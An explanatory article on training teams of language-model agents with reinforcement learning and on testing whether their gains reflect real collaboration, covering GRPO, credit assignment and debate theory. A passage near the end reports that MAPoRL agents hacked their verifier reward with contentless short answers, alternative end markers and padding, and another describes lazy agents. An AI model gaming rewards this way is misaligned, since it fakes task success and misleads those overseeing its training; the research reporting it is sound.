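# Training teams of language-model agents to collaborate, and testing whether the collaboration is real

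## Language-model agents, shared environments and learning from reward

Multi-agent reinforcement learning for language models trains several AI agents to carry out a task together. Each agent runs on a large language model, a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The agents exchange messages, act on a shared environment and see the results. A training program then adjusts the models so that the messages and actions that led to a good result become more likely. Researchers have built such teams for programming, mathematics, planning puzzles and games. A team often scores higher than one model answering once, but that alone does not show that the agents collaborate, because the team also runs the model more times, writes more text and may have tools that the single model did not have.

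### A coder and a tester

An agent is a language model, with its prompt and tools, that observes, writes messages and acts over several turns. A team is two or more agents working on one task, and an agent's role is its job in the team, such as coder, tester or planner. The agents work in an interactive environment, which is a program that gives them observations, accepts their actions and returns results and rewards.

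In *Stronger-MAS*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a team of two agents, a coder and a tester. The coder reads a programming problem and writes a program. The tester writes unit tests for the same problem, each pairing an input with the output a correct program should give. The environment runs the program on the tests. On the next turn, each agent reads the earlier program and tests and revises its own part. This repeats until the program passes the tests or the team reaches the limit of four turns.

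Agreement between the coder and the tester is weak evidence that the program works, since both may have misread the problem in the same way. The reward therefore relies on checks from outside their loop. The team reward, a single score for the joint result, is the share of a trusted set of tests that the final program passes. Zhao and colleagues add a local reward for each role. The coder's reward is the pass rate of its own code. The tester's reward is the share of its tests that a known-correct program passes, so a test with a wrong expected output lowers it.

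### The formal model

Theorists call such a situation a Markov game. The state of the game at any moment includes everything relevant, here the current program, the tests and the last results. Each agent sees only part of the state, its private observation, and chooses an action. Together, the actions determine the next state, perhaps with some chance involved, and each agent receives a reward. The rewards may conflict, as in poker, or partly conflict, as in a negotiation.

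In the fully cooperative case every agent receives the same reward. The name for this case is a decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, defines it by these ingredients:

- a finite set of agents and a set of states, with a probability for each starting state;
- for each agent, a set of actions and a set of observations;
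- a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state after a given state and a given combination of actions;
- an observation function, which gives the probability of what the agents will see;
- one reward function for the whole team;
- a number of steps after which the game ends, or a discount that makes later rewards count for less.

A policy is a rule for choosing the next action. Each agent's policy can depend only on that agent's own history of observations and actions. A solution is the set of policies, one per agent, with the highest expected total reward. A message is an ordinary action whose text appears in another agent's observation.

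The agents' private histories make the problem hard. In a three-step game where two agents each have two possible actions and two possible observations, each agent can have any of seven observation histories (one at the start, two after the first step, four after the second). A deterministic policy picks an action for each history, which gives 2⁷ = 128 policies per agent and 16,384 pairs. With five steps there are 31 histories, more than two billion policies per agent and over four quintillion pairs. Amato notes that, in the worst case, the computation needed to find the best joint policy grows roughly doubly exponentially, while a problem with one agent and a fully visible state can be solved in polynomial time. In language tasks, researchers use trial and error to find a good joint policy and don't search for the exact optimum.

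Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, applied the definition to language models. An agent's observation is its prompt, its action is a complete written response, and a set of rules or a scoring model computes the joint reward. Treating each token as an action would leave fewer options at each step but make the game very long. They consider the best choice an open question.

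The coder and tester fit the Dec-POMDP only if the team reward is their only reward. Adding local rewards can make their interests differ slightly, so Zhao and colleagues use the more general Markov game. Some newer systems don't fit either model well. Zhang (2026) points out in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* that a lead agent may create helpers during a task, while the classical definitions fix the number of agents in advance.

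### Training together, acting apart

Most cooperative methods use centralized training for decentralized execution. During training, the learning program may use information that no single agent will have later, such as the true state, the other agents' policies, and an estimate of how well the whole team is doing. Once training ends, each agent acts only on its own history. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, traces the idea to the economics of team decisions in the 1950s and says he knows of no formal definition of it.

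Under fully centralized control, one controller receives every observation and chooses every action, so the team is in effect a single agent with a very large set of possible actions. In fully decentralized learning, each agent trains by itself and treats the others as part of its environment. This is simple to build, but each agent's environment keeps changing because the others are learning too.

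For the coder and tester, centralized training means that the learning program can evaluate both agents' outputs together and use the result to adjust each agent. The traditional tool for this is a central critic, a second network that has access to everything and predicts the team's eventual score. Liu, Chen and colleagues argue that such critics scale badly to the huge range of possible prompts and responses. They instead estimate the expected score by averaging over a group of sampled team runs, an idea they took from a method for training single models.

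### GRPO, with an example

Reinforcement learning trains a language model by sampling answers, scoring them and shifting the model's probabilities toward higher-scoring answers. The scores often come from a program. *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) calls such scores verifiable rewards and gives unit tests as one of the standard examples.

A raw score is a poor guide for learning, though. Passing 60% of the tests is a fine result on a very hard problem and a bad one on an easy problem. What the learner needs is the advantage: how much better this answer did than the model's usual answer to the same problem. The older method PPO (proximal policy optimization) trains a value model to predict the usual score, and that value model is typically about as large as the model in training. Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which the DeepSeek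 team introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), drops the value model. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt and compares each with the group's average:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ) / σ

Here Rᵢ is the reward of answer i, μ is the group's average reward, and σ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a measure of their spread.

Suppose the coder writes four programs for one problem, and each program earns a reward of 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise. If only the first passes, the average reward is 0.25. The squared distances from that average are 0.5625 for the first program and 0.0625 for each of the other three. Their mean is 0.1875, and its square root is the standard deviation, σ ≈ 0.433.

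| Program | Reward | Reward minus average | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | +0.75 | +1.73 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

The update makes the tokens of program 1 more likely and those of the other three less likely. A clipping rule limits how much one update can gain by shifting any token's probability, and a penalty keeps the model close to a reference copy. If three programs had passed and one had failed, each success would have received +0.58 and the failure −1.73. The rarer result in a group always carries more weight per answer.

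If all four attempts pass, or all four fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the group. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026) explain in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* that the formula then becomes zero divided by zero, so implementations either add a small constant to the denominator or skip the group. With GRPO, the model therefore learns only from problems it solves sometimes but not always.

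Researchers have not settled whether dividing by σ is a good idea. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) defends it as an automatic step size that takes larger steps where rewards vary little. Shen and colleagues count it among the method's sources of statistical bias. Early results with the division were good enough. Training with 64 sampled answers per question raised DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on the harder MATH set.

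GRPO's comparison is fair only between answers to the same prompt. In a team, prompts differ by role and turn. For example, the tester's second prompt contains what the coder wrote in the first turn. Team versions of GRPO therefore have to group samples by agent and turn.

### One set of weights or several

A team can run on a shared policy, which is one set of trained weights for all roles, or on separate policies, with one set for each role. With a shared policy, a coder and a tester are the same model under different prompts, and the training program pools their experience into one update. With separate policies, the program updates each model using only its own role's experience, so the models can diverge and specialize. Zhao and colleagues started both versions from the same base model and concluded that the better choice depends on the task.

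Self-play is an older use of shared weights, in which a model trains with copies of itself as the other players. It suits competitive games because the opponent improves at the same rate as the learner, and nobody has to program one. Zhao and colleagues cite SPIRAL, a 2025 system that trained a single language model this way on zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. In cooperative tasks, a model that does well with its own copy may do badly with an unfamiliar partner, because copies share the same habits, including odd ones.

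### Who earned the reward?

When the coder and tester receive one score for a finished program, the credit assignment problem is to work out how much each contributed. If the tester writes a single trivial test and the coder gets the program right unaided, the team still earns a perfect reward, and training reinforces the trivial test along with the good program. If this happens often enough, the tester may become a lazy agent, one that contributes almost nothing while its partner does the work. A shared reward can also discourage good work. If a useful test exposes a real bug but the coder fails to fix it, the team scores zero, and the update makes useful tests less likely.

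Local rewards help only partly. The tester's local reward in *Stronger-MAS* penalizes wrong tests but not trivially easy ones, since a correct program passes those too. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) states the aim more exactly, saying that each agent's learning signal should reflect its marginal contribution, which is the difference it made to the joint reward. Estimating that difference requires estimating what the joint reward would have been if the agent had acted differently, which the training records don't contain.

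A single model has the problem too, since GRPO gives every token of an answer the same advantage, whether or not the token was useful. In a team, credit must also be divided among agents, turns and messages. Zhang argues informally, without a proof, that as the record covered by one final score gets longer, the signal for any single decision becomes harder to tell from noise.

### What counts as real collaboration

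A team's gain counts as real collaboration when it depends on what the agents pass to one another and the same resources would not produce it without that exchange. Five agents that answer separately and take a majority vote may well beat one agent, but this isn't collaboration because nothing has passed between them. A tester's comments may lead to a better program, but that gain doesn't count either if the coder could have done equally well by spending the same effort checking its own work.

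*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) distinguishes "more agents" from "more samples" and "more thinking". It defines a thread as a chain of model calls in which each call reads only the task and the chain's own earlier output. Running many short threads and combining their answers by a fixed rule counts as more samples, while running one long thread counts as more thinking. A system counts as more agents only when some call reads another thread's output. By this standard, the natural comparison for the coder and tester is one agent that writes a program, writes its own tests and revises, all in a single thread.

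The gain over a single quick answer then splits in two:

team score − single score = (team score − best score without exchange) + (best score without exchange − single score)

where "best score without exchange" means the best that any non-communicating method could reach on the team's budget. The first bracket is the coordination effect and the second is what extra computing buys. If a single answer is right 60% of the time, the best method without exchange 70% and the team 73%, then ten of the thirteen points come from computing and three from coordination. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of Collective AI*, propose the same comparison as a ratio, here 73/70 or about 1.04, and speak of genuine collaboration gain only when the ratio is above 1.

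"The same resources" can refer to different things. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi lists six: thinking tokens, total tokens, money, time, the number of independent samples, and calls to outside tools. No experiment can equalize all of them, so a researcher has to declare which ones count before looking at the results. The best score possible without exchange is also unknown in practice, because researchers can try only some methods. The claim of a coordination effect fails if a method without exchange matches the team's score using no more of the declared resources. Beating one such method doesn't prove the claim, because a better method may exist.

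The first half of the definition needs separate evidence, because an agent that can read another's message may still ignore it. A team could even beat a weak baseline because its two role prompts produce more varied attempts, even if the messages have no effect.

When a team scores higher, then, at least five explanations compete with real collaboration:

1. More samples. Two agents over four turns make about eight model calls where a single agent makes one, and more attempts mean more chances of a hit.
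2. More thinking. Revision takes tokens, and a lone agent with those tokens could have revised too.
3. Tools or facts that the single agent lacked. If the team can run its program and the lone coder cannot, the credit may belong to the test runner. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), a study of pairs whose members each hold part of a problem, guards against this by also giving all the parts to one agent.
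4. Better individual skill. Training on thousands of programming problems makes the coder a better coder, and the improvement may survive when the tester is gone.
5. Learning the format of the workflow. An untrained model may put its code in the wrong place or forget the marker that ends the conversation. Training soon cures this, and the score climbs though the agents work together no better than before. *The Collaboration Tax* reduces the problem by having a model translate free text into a structured answer, which an ordinary program then scores.

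Several of these can operate at once, and a control for one leaves the others standing.

Researchers also differ over whether to judge collaboration by its outcome or its process. Fan and colleagues, like Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, use the outcome, measured as the final score at a given cost. *AgentWorld* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks for groups of agents, examines the process by measuring the share of the agents' actions that causally contributed to success. This share ranged from 0.125 to 0.320 across four models, all well below the strongest now available. GPT-5 Mini sent the most messages, 44.1 per task, but came third in tasks solved, with 36.0%, so the number of messages is evidently a bad proxy for collaboration. Every failed task counts as zero in the average contribution share, so a low figure can reflect wasted effort, failed tasks or both. For example, a team that solved half its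 tasks, with 60% of its actions contributing in those, would score 0.30.

*The Collaboration Tax* combines the two approaches. It compares the pair's score with that of the fully informed single agent, and it codes the dialogue for steps such as whether either agent asked its partner a specific factual question and whether the agent that received information then reworked its answer. The coding can show whether a pair failed because nobody asked or because one agent asked, got the fact and never redid the calculation, even when both faults lead to the same wrong answer.

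## What theory says exchanging messages can add

A message can give an agent a new fact or lead it to reconsider facts it already had. Information theory gives firm results about new facts, but the theory of reconsidering is less settled, and its conclusions depend on assumptions about how agents influence one another.

### When every agent sees the same input

Suppose five agents receive the same exam question and discuss it. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that their discussion cannot contain any information about the right answer that was not already in the question.

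The proof uses mutual information, written I(A; B | C). This is the amount by which learning B reduces uncertainty about A for someone who already knows C. Let Y be the right answer, S the input that every agent sees, X₁ to X_K the private inputs of K agents, and H the full transcript of their conversation. If

I(Y; X₁, …, X_K | S) = 0,

then, whatever the rules of the conversation,

I(Y; H | S) = 0.

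When all agents get the same prompt, the private inputs are empty and the condition holds automatically.

Each message depends on the sender's private input, the shared input, earlier messages and randomness in text generation. The earlier messages depend on the same things, so the whole transcript is a function of the inputs and randomness unrelated to the answer. Computing something from data cannot increase what the data reveal, by a standard theorem called the data processing inequality. An ideal reasoner, which draws every valid inference from what it sees, would therefore do equally well with or without the transcript if it saw all the inputs.

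The proposition assumes that no outside information enters the conversation. It therefore does not cover a coder and a tester that run their program, because the test results come from the environment. But a lone coder with the same test runner would get such results too.

### Facts that matter only together

The condition concerns all the private inputs together, since checking them one at a time, or even in pairs, can miss useful information. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's example, three agents each hold one random bit, and the answer is the exclusive or (XOR) of the three bits, which is 1 if the number of ones is odd and 0 if it is even. If the bits are 1, 0 and 1, the answer is 0.

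| Bits available | What follows | Best chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| First only | The other two may add an odd or an even number of ones | 50% |
| First and second | The answer is 1 if the third bit is 0, and 0 if it is 1 | 50% |
| All three | There are two ones, so the answer is 0 | 100% |

When an answer depends on three bits, each held by a different agent, two agents that tell each other everything they know still have to guess. The third bit determines the answer only for an agent that has the other two, which information theorists call synergy.

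Pooling useful private information can improve a team's answer, but the agents still have to disclose the facts and combine them correctly. If an answer needs six private facts and each independently has a 90% chance of reaching the transcript, all six will be there only 53% of the time.

### Talk as a way to spend computation

One objection is that no language model is an ideal reasoner. The question "What is 7,919 × 6,841?" completely determines its answer, so discussion can't add information about it. But a model that answers immediately may get it wrong, and a second look may correct the mistake.

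Sajjadi Mohammadabadi accepts this. The proposition does not rank extra samples, longer reasoning and debate as ways to use computation. It also does not rule out that a debate could do better than a majority vote with the same number of tokens.

If agents with identical prompts and no outside feedback beat a single agent, the gain came from computation rather than from pooling facts. Only experiments can show whether conversation is a better use of that computation than the alternatives, and the nine published studies in Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's audit mostly suggest that it is not.

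Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also discusses a bolder claim by Tran and Kiela, who use the data processing inequality to argue that, for a fixed number of thinking tokens, passing reasoning between agents cannot beat giving all the tokens to one agent. Their argument assumes that the single agent reasons as well over a long text as over a short one. If long contexts degrade its reasoning, splitting the work could still help.

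### When talk corrects and when it misleads

An agent that reads its partners' answers may fix a mistake or abandon a correct answer. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi models this with two constants. In each round, a wrong agent becomes right with probability a, and a right agent becomes wrong with probability b. If a share p of the agents is right, one round changes that share by

(1 − p)a − pb,

which is zero at the threshold

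p* = a / (a + b).

On average, agents below the threshold improve and agents above it get worse. With a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, the threshold is 75%. Talk is then three times as likely to correct a wrong agent as to mislead a right one, but it still harms a team that starts above 75%, because the team has more than three times as many right agents as wrong ones. If 80 of 100 agents are right, talk corrects 6 of the 20 wrong ones and misleads 8 of the 80 right ones, leaving 78 right. If only 60 are right, it corrects 12 and misleads 6, leaving 66 right. Each further round closes 40% of the remaining distance to 75%.

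An outside check, such as a test runner, can raise the threshold. If the test runner accepts every correct change but only a tenth of the wrong ones, b falls to 0.01 and the threshold becomes about 97%.

The model's weak point is that its switching probabilities are constant, while an agent probably switches more readily when all its partners disagree with it than when only one does. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi lists two alternatives in which the pressure to switch grows with the share of partners that hold the opposite view. In these alternatives, a and b are the switching probabilities when every partner disagrees.

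| How influence grows | Result with a = 0.3 and b = 0.1 |
|---|---|
| It stays constant | Accuracy moves toward 75% from either side |
| In proportion to the opposing share | Accuracy rises from any starting point between 0% and 100% |
| With the square of the opposing share | Accuracy rises if it starts above 25% and falls if it starts below |

A team that starts at 80% therefore gets worse under the first assumption and better under the other two. The 75% figure illustrates how conformity can hurt, but we can't use it to predict how an actual team will behave without first measuring how that team's agents respond to disagreement.

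Agents can switch between right and wrong answers without influencing each other. For example, agents might ignore each other and answer every question twice, with an 80% chance of being right each time. Of 100 first answers, on average 20 would be wrong, and 16 of those would be right on the second try. Of the 80 right answers, 16 would become wrong. Counting these switches would give a = 0.8 for corrected answers and b = 0.2 for lost ones, although no agent influenced another. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi therefore recommends comparing the switches with those in a run without communication. Comparing the estimated threshold with the team's starting accuracy is not an independent test either, because the threshold exceeds the starting accuracy exactly when accuracy rose in the same data.

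### Why debate may leave the average unchanged

In multi-agent debate, several agents answer a question, spend a few rounds reading one another's answers and answering again, and then vote. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) models each agent's belief as a set of weights, one for each possible answer. The agent gives each answer with a probability proportional to its weight. After each round, it adds 1 to an answer's weight for every agent that gave that answer, itself included.

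Three identical agents each start with a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on a wrong one, so each is right 60% of the time. On average, 1.8 of their three answers will be right. When each agent adds the three answers to its weights, the expected weight on the right answer becomes 4.8 out of 8, which is again 60%. In a single debate, three right answers raise the belief to 75% and three wrong ones lower it to 37.5%, but over many debates the changes average out. A process whose expected next value equals its current value is a martingale.

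The theorem requires that an agent's belief in the right answer equal the average belief of the agents it reads. This holds for identical agents that all read each other. In a mixed group, an agent that starts below the average of those it reads gains from the exchange, and an agent that starts above that average loses. Choi and colleagues show that a measure of the whole group's belief is still a martingale in a mixed group.

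Voting does raise accuracy in this model. If the three agents vote before talking, the majority is right 64.8% of the time, compared with 60% for one agent. Choi and colleagues prove that a large enough vote is almost certain to succeed whenever the right answer is the single most likely one, even if its probability is well below half. When three options have probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%, their general guarantee applies only above 300 agents, but they also give a separate bound for small teams.

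Exchanging messages can remove the advantage of a majority vote. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi analyses agents that sometimes copy a randomly chosen partner. Copying leaves each agent's average accuracy unchanged but makes the answers more alike, until all agents agree. The unanimous answer is then right only as often as one agent's initial answer, so the three agents' accuracy would fall from 64.8% back to 60%.

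When Choi and colleagues ran real debates, the agents' average accuracy stayed nearly flat from round to round, and voting alone accounted for most of the gains over a single agent. The flat average fits the martingale, but agents that ignored each other would also produce it. A deeper problem is that the model's agents count answers and ignore the reasons behind them. A checkable proof and a bare guess each add 1 to a weight, but the main hope for debate is that a good argument will persuade more than a bad one.

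Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, get a different result by having agents state how confident they are. If agents tend to be more confident when they are right, the expected belief in the right answer rises. In the example above, if a right answer adds 1.5 to its weight and a wrong one adds 1, the average belief rises from 60% to 63.5% in one round. Zhu and colleagues also show that more varied first answers can raise the starting chance of success, without changing what the debate itself does.

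Choi and colleagues also tried to break the balance. In one version, an agent that had given the right answer kept it for the rest of the debate. Accuracy rose well above that of a plain vote, but the method needs the answer key. They also tried two practical substitutes. In one, agents kept any answer that matched the previous round's majority, and in the other, they adopted the majority's answer 30% of the time. Both beat ordinary debate on average, but neither beat the plain vote.

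*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) describes a more hopeful theory by Hu and colleagues, who model agents that infer a hidden concept behind the question. They prove that debate can beat the initial vote under certain further conditions. Their theorem is compatible with the previous one because the two start from different assumptions about how agents update.

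Debate can also make answers worse. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025), Wynn, Satija and Hadfield compared a vote on the agents' first answers with a vote after debate. On CommonSenseQA, a set of questions about everyday knowledge, debate lowered accuracy every time. The agents may have copied one another or been persuaded by wrong arguments, but the scores alone are not enough to tell which.

### What a message has to carry

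When agents hold different facts, Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, divide the problem of communication into sufficiency, selection and utilization. Messages are sufficient if their format preserves the information needed for the joint decision. Selection is the sender's task of finding and sending the relevant facts, and utilization is the receiver's task of drawing the right conclusion from them.

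In their simplest example, one agent knows which of two connector types a customer ordered, and another knows which type arrived. The two types are equally likely and independent, so each agent can only estimate a 50% chance that the connectors match. Both estimates are correct, but exchanging them reveals nothing, because each agent would have said 50% whatever it had seen. If the agents exchange the connector types instead, they know for certain whether the connectors match.

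Chu and Shen define the reporting loss as the information about the outcome that is still missing after every agent has reported an exact probability:

Δ_P = I(Y; U | S, P*).

Here U is all the private evidence, S is the shared information and P* is the reported probabilities. In the connector example, the loss is one bit, or about 0.693 in nats, the unit Chu and Shen use.

Probabilities alone are enough when the private observations are independent once the outcome and the shared information are fixed. Suppose a machine is as likely to be faulty as not, and a public inspection that is right 75% of the time indicates a fault. Three agents each have a private sensor that is right 70% of the time, and all three sensors also indicate a fault. The inspection makes the odds of a fault 3 to 1, and each agent's sensor raises that agent's odds to 7 to 1. Multiplying the three agents' odds gives 343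 to 1, but that counts the public inspection three times. Dividing by 3 twice removes the extra counts and leaves about 38 to 1, or 97%. Chu and Shen call this corrected pooling. It recovered the exact probability for all 32 combinations of readings with both of their main models, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-27B.

As the theory predicted, corrected pooling failed in a longer version of the connector task, where the agents also had to compare capacity and temperature ratings. Pooled probabilities gave 44 right answers out of 60, while forwarding the specifications gave 60 out of 60. Both Qwen models had reported exactly the right probabilities, so the message format caused the errors. Chu and Shen then varied the reporting loss over nine settings of another task. For the 27B model, the measured penalty for pooling stayed within 0.020 nats of the prediction. The 9B model's results fit the theory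 less closely because it made errors in estimating probabilities and in reading complete evidence.

To study selection, Chu and Shen gave one agent a table of yes-or-no entries and another agent the code of the entry to look up. If only the table holder may speak, its message has to cover every possible code, so the length grows in proportion to the table. If the code holder speaks first, a 64-entry table requires only six bits for the code and one for the reply. With a limit of 64 delivered tokens, a fixed rule that sent as many entries as would fit produced 74 right answers out of 100, while asking first produced 100. When both agents could see the code from the start, both methods scored 100, so the advantage came from learning which entry was needed.

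The advantage of asking first also depended on the message format. Chu and Shen's standard messages labelled each entry separately. When a program packed the table into hexadecimal digits, tables of up to 64 entries fitted within the 64-token limit, and sending everything at once worked as well as asking first. Asking first also took three model calls instead of one and, for the 27B model, about 12,200 tokens of total processing instead of 4,700. Because the limit applied only to messages, the comparison of 100 against 74 does not control for total processing.

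Utilization failed on a table with 1,024 entries. The final reader, a model that saw the messages and gave the answer, received the whole packed table but answered only 22 of 25 cases correctly. It answered all 25 when given the same prompt and a larger allowance for reasoning, so the errors came from too little computation.

Some agents left needed information out of their messages. Gemma-4-E4B, a smaller model from another family, omitted the code in 32 of 50 exchanges, and it got 35 answers right when asking first, compared with 37 under the fixed rule. It answered correctly in all 16 cases where both the code and the right entry arrived. In the longer connector task, the Qwen models got 50 and 53 of 60 answers right in a sequential discussion, but both got all 60 right when each agent chose its facts independently. Every error in the discussion involved a missing fact. Chu and Shen attribute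 the omissions to how they divided the message limit, because the resulting guidance was for the first speaker to send at most two of its three relevant facts.

In these artificial tasks, the agents chose which facts to send and a program copied the values into the messages, so no agent could misstate a fact. Chu and Shen leave open whether the results hold for freer conversation, such as in HiddenBench, a benchmark that divides facts among agents.

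### Whether a team needs fewer training examples

Chu and Shen used existing models without training them. Su and Wu (2026), in *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Outperform?*, ask whether a team can learn a task from fewer examples than a single agent. They calculate how many examples are enough for the trained policy's expected reward to be, with high probability, within ε of the best that kind of policy can achieve.

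In this theoretical model, a response consists of K segments. Each agent has its own weights and writes one segment after reading the earlier ones. The total reward is the average of K rewards, one per segment. The subtasks are independent if each segment's reward depends only on the prompt and that segment, and dependent if the reward also depends on what earlier agents wrote.

Let d be the number of trainable parameters in the single agent and dᵢ the number in agent i. The results below omit constants and logarithms.

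| Training | Examples that suffice | Relative to one agent, for four agents with d/4 parameters each |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | d / ε² | 1 |
| Team, independent subtasks | (largest dᵢ) / ε² | 1/4 |
| Team, dependent subtasks | K² × (sum of all dᵢ) / ε² | 16 |

With K equal and independent subtasks, the team needs about 1/K as many examples as a single agent. With dependent subtasks, an early agent's errors spread to later agents, which in the worst case adds a factor of K². A team of four then keeps an advantage only if all its agents together have less than about a sixteenth of the single agent's trainable parameters. Teams of full-sized models gain nothing even when the subtasks are independent, because the largest dᵢ then equals d.

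The predicted saving comes from dividing the work. It appears where no agent's reward depends on what the others wrote, so the agents don't need to exchange messages. It would be a real benefit of training a team, but it would not come from coordination.

Few real tasks split into fully independent subtasks, but a designer may treat the subtasks as independent anyway. Su and Wu write α for the largest difference this causes between the true reward and the split reward. Their guarantee requires ε to be more than 2α, and the number of examples needed rises steeply as ε approaches that limit. With ε = 0.1 and α = 0.03, the team keeps its advantage only if its largest agent has at most about 16% of the single agent's parameters, again ignoring logarithms. A team of four equal agents, each with 25%, would lose the advantage.

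The analysis also assumes rewards between 0 and 1, responses of limited length, bounded parameters, policies that change smoothly with their parameters, and training examples drawn independently from a fixed distribution. Agents that learn by acting in an environment often violate the last assumption. The formulas are upper limits on the number of examples required, and either method might need far fewer, so comparing the limits suggests where team training should need fewer examples but doesn't prove that it does.

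Su and Wu's experiments agreed with the predictions. They trained small networks on artificial number problems and Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. For independent subtasks, they joined several unrelated questions into one task. For dependent ones, they had one agent think and the next solve. The team needed fewer examples than a single agent when the subtasks were independent, but more when they were dependent, and the gap was wider with more agents. Su and Wu leave partly dependent subtasks for future work, and the subtasks of a coder and a tester would usually be of this kind.

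## Training a team on one shared score

In the basic training experiment, a team attempts a task, a program or a second model scores the joint result, and the training program uses that score to adjust every agent. The main methods differ in where the score comes from and which attempts they compare.

### Debate with a learned judge

In *MAPoRL*, Park, Han and colleagues (2025) trained small language models to debate. The agents first answered alone, then read one another's answers and revised their own over several turns, and finally voted. The questions came from GSM8K and from ANLI, a set of deliberately tricky questions about whether one statement follows from another.

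To score the answers, Park and colleagues trained a verifier, a second language model that estimates the probability that an answer is right. Its judgments were correct about 91% of the time. An agent's reward for an answer combines the verifier's score for that answer with the average score of all the agents' answers on later turns. Without discounting, the reward for a first answer in a three-turn debate is

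(own score + average score on turn 2 + average score on turn 3) / 3.

A wrong first answer that scores 0.2 still earns a reward of 0.6 if both later averages are 0.8. This rewards an agent for a mistake that helped the others find the answer, but it gives the same reward for a mistake that everyone ignored.

Park and colleagues also tried bonuses for particular behaviour. One set rewards an agent for correcting its own answer and penalizes it for abandoning a right one. Another rewards or penalizes the agent in the same way when the majority changes its answer after the agent has spoken. With an extra bonus for siding with a correct majority, agents abandoned a right answer that the majority shared in 2.7% of cases, down from 5.3%. Of the bonuses for influencing others, rewarding agents for persuading them with right answers didn't help. Rewarding wrong answers that still led the majority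 to the right one improved the corresponding measure by 17%. Park and colleagues call this gain substantial, but the measure rose only from about 1.5 to 1.8 percentage points.

The argument for training the agents together comes from a small game. On each turn an agent either contributes a partial idea, which is less likely to be right at once, or plays safe. If the agents contribute enough, they solve the problem. In a two-turn version, an agent does best to contribute when

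(R_syn − R_ind) × π ≥ R_ind − R_col,

where π is the chance that the partner contributes, and the three rewards are for solving the problem together, playing safe and contributing. With rewards of 1, 0.6 and 0.4, contributing pays only if the partner does so at least half the time. An agent that trains beside a fixed, unhelpful partner therefore learns to play safe. The game assumes that some questions need joint effort, so it can't show that school maths questions are of that kind.

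Park and colleagues trained pairs of agents built on Phi-3-mini, a 3.4-billion-parameter model, and tested teams of three. Agents trained on ANLI also did better on GSM8K, which this training did not include.

| Team of three on GSM8K | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 67.7% | 68.8% | 64.0% |
| Trained on ANLI | 67.7% | 71.2% | 72.0% |

The first turn is the same for both because training covered only the later turns. One untrained agent scored 60.9%. Voting on the first answers added 6.8 points, and the trained discussion added another 4.3. But three agents over three turns make nine model calls, and a vote among nine independent answers might have gained some of those 4.3 points.

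Park and colleagues also checked whether the agents had simply become better at maths by giving the trained models the original questions with no discussion to read. The models scored 60.4% and 61.1%, almost the same as before training, so better individual skill doesn't explain the gain.

This check doesn't rule out the possibility that agents improve just by learning to adopt the highest-scoring answer. On every later turn, the debate prompt gives each agent the verifier's scores for its own answer and each partner's. A simple program could pick the highest-scoring of the three first answers without any discussion, but none of the paper's five main experiments includes such a program as a baseline.

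The agents also learned to exploit the verifier, a problem known as reward hacking. They wrote answers too short to contain any reasoning. When Park and colleagues penalized answers under 50 tokens, some agents got around the penalty with alternative end markers, and others padded their answers on ANLI with meaningless text. Park and colleagues also tried fine-tuning the model on the best 1,280 of 12,800 recorded debates instead of using reinforcement learning, but its accuracy on the third turn fell to 52.5%.

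### One score for two responses

Liu and colleagues call their method MAGRPO, for multi-agent group relative policy optimization. It needs neither a learned verifier nor a value model. The agents write their responses at the same time, without seeing each other's, and a program joins the responses and scores the result. The training program samples several joint attempts at the same task and computes an advantage for each:

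A = score of this joint attempt − average score of the group.

The method subtracts the average score from each attempt's score and gives the result, called the advantage, to every agent in that attempt. If four attempts score 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, the average is 0.5 and the advantages are +0.4, 0, −0.1 and −0.3. Training then makes both responses in the first attempt more likely, even if only one of them was good. Unlike standard GRPO, the formula doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the scores.

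Liu and colleagues prefer a shared reward because dividing it among the agents can lead them to make choices that lower the team's total. In their example, two agents earn 10 in total if both choose option A, 7 if only one does and 0 if neither does. Suppose the designer splits the 10 equally but gives 6 of the 7 to the agent that chose B. Each agent then gains by switching to B while the other stays with A, and the team ends up with 7 instead of 10.

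Liu and colleagues first trained two agents to summarize Reddit posts, one briefly and the other in detail. The reward depended on the relative length and vocabulary of the two summaries, their overlap in wording, and the variety of transition words. It did not measure accuracy. The two trained models, with 1.7 billion parameters each, earned a normalized return of 94.5%, compared with 36.7% for an untrained model with 4 billion. The researchers acknowledge that such simple rewards may invite reward hacking.

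In the programming task, one agent wrote a helper function and the other wrote the main function. The reward had several levels: the functions had to exist, the syntax had to be valid, and then the team earned points for each test passed. The team also earned a bonus if the main function called the helper, and a larger one if the main function also did substantial work of its own.

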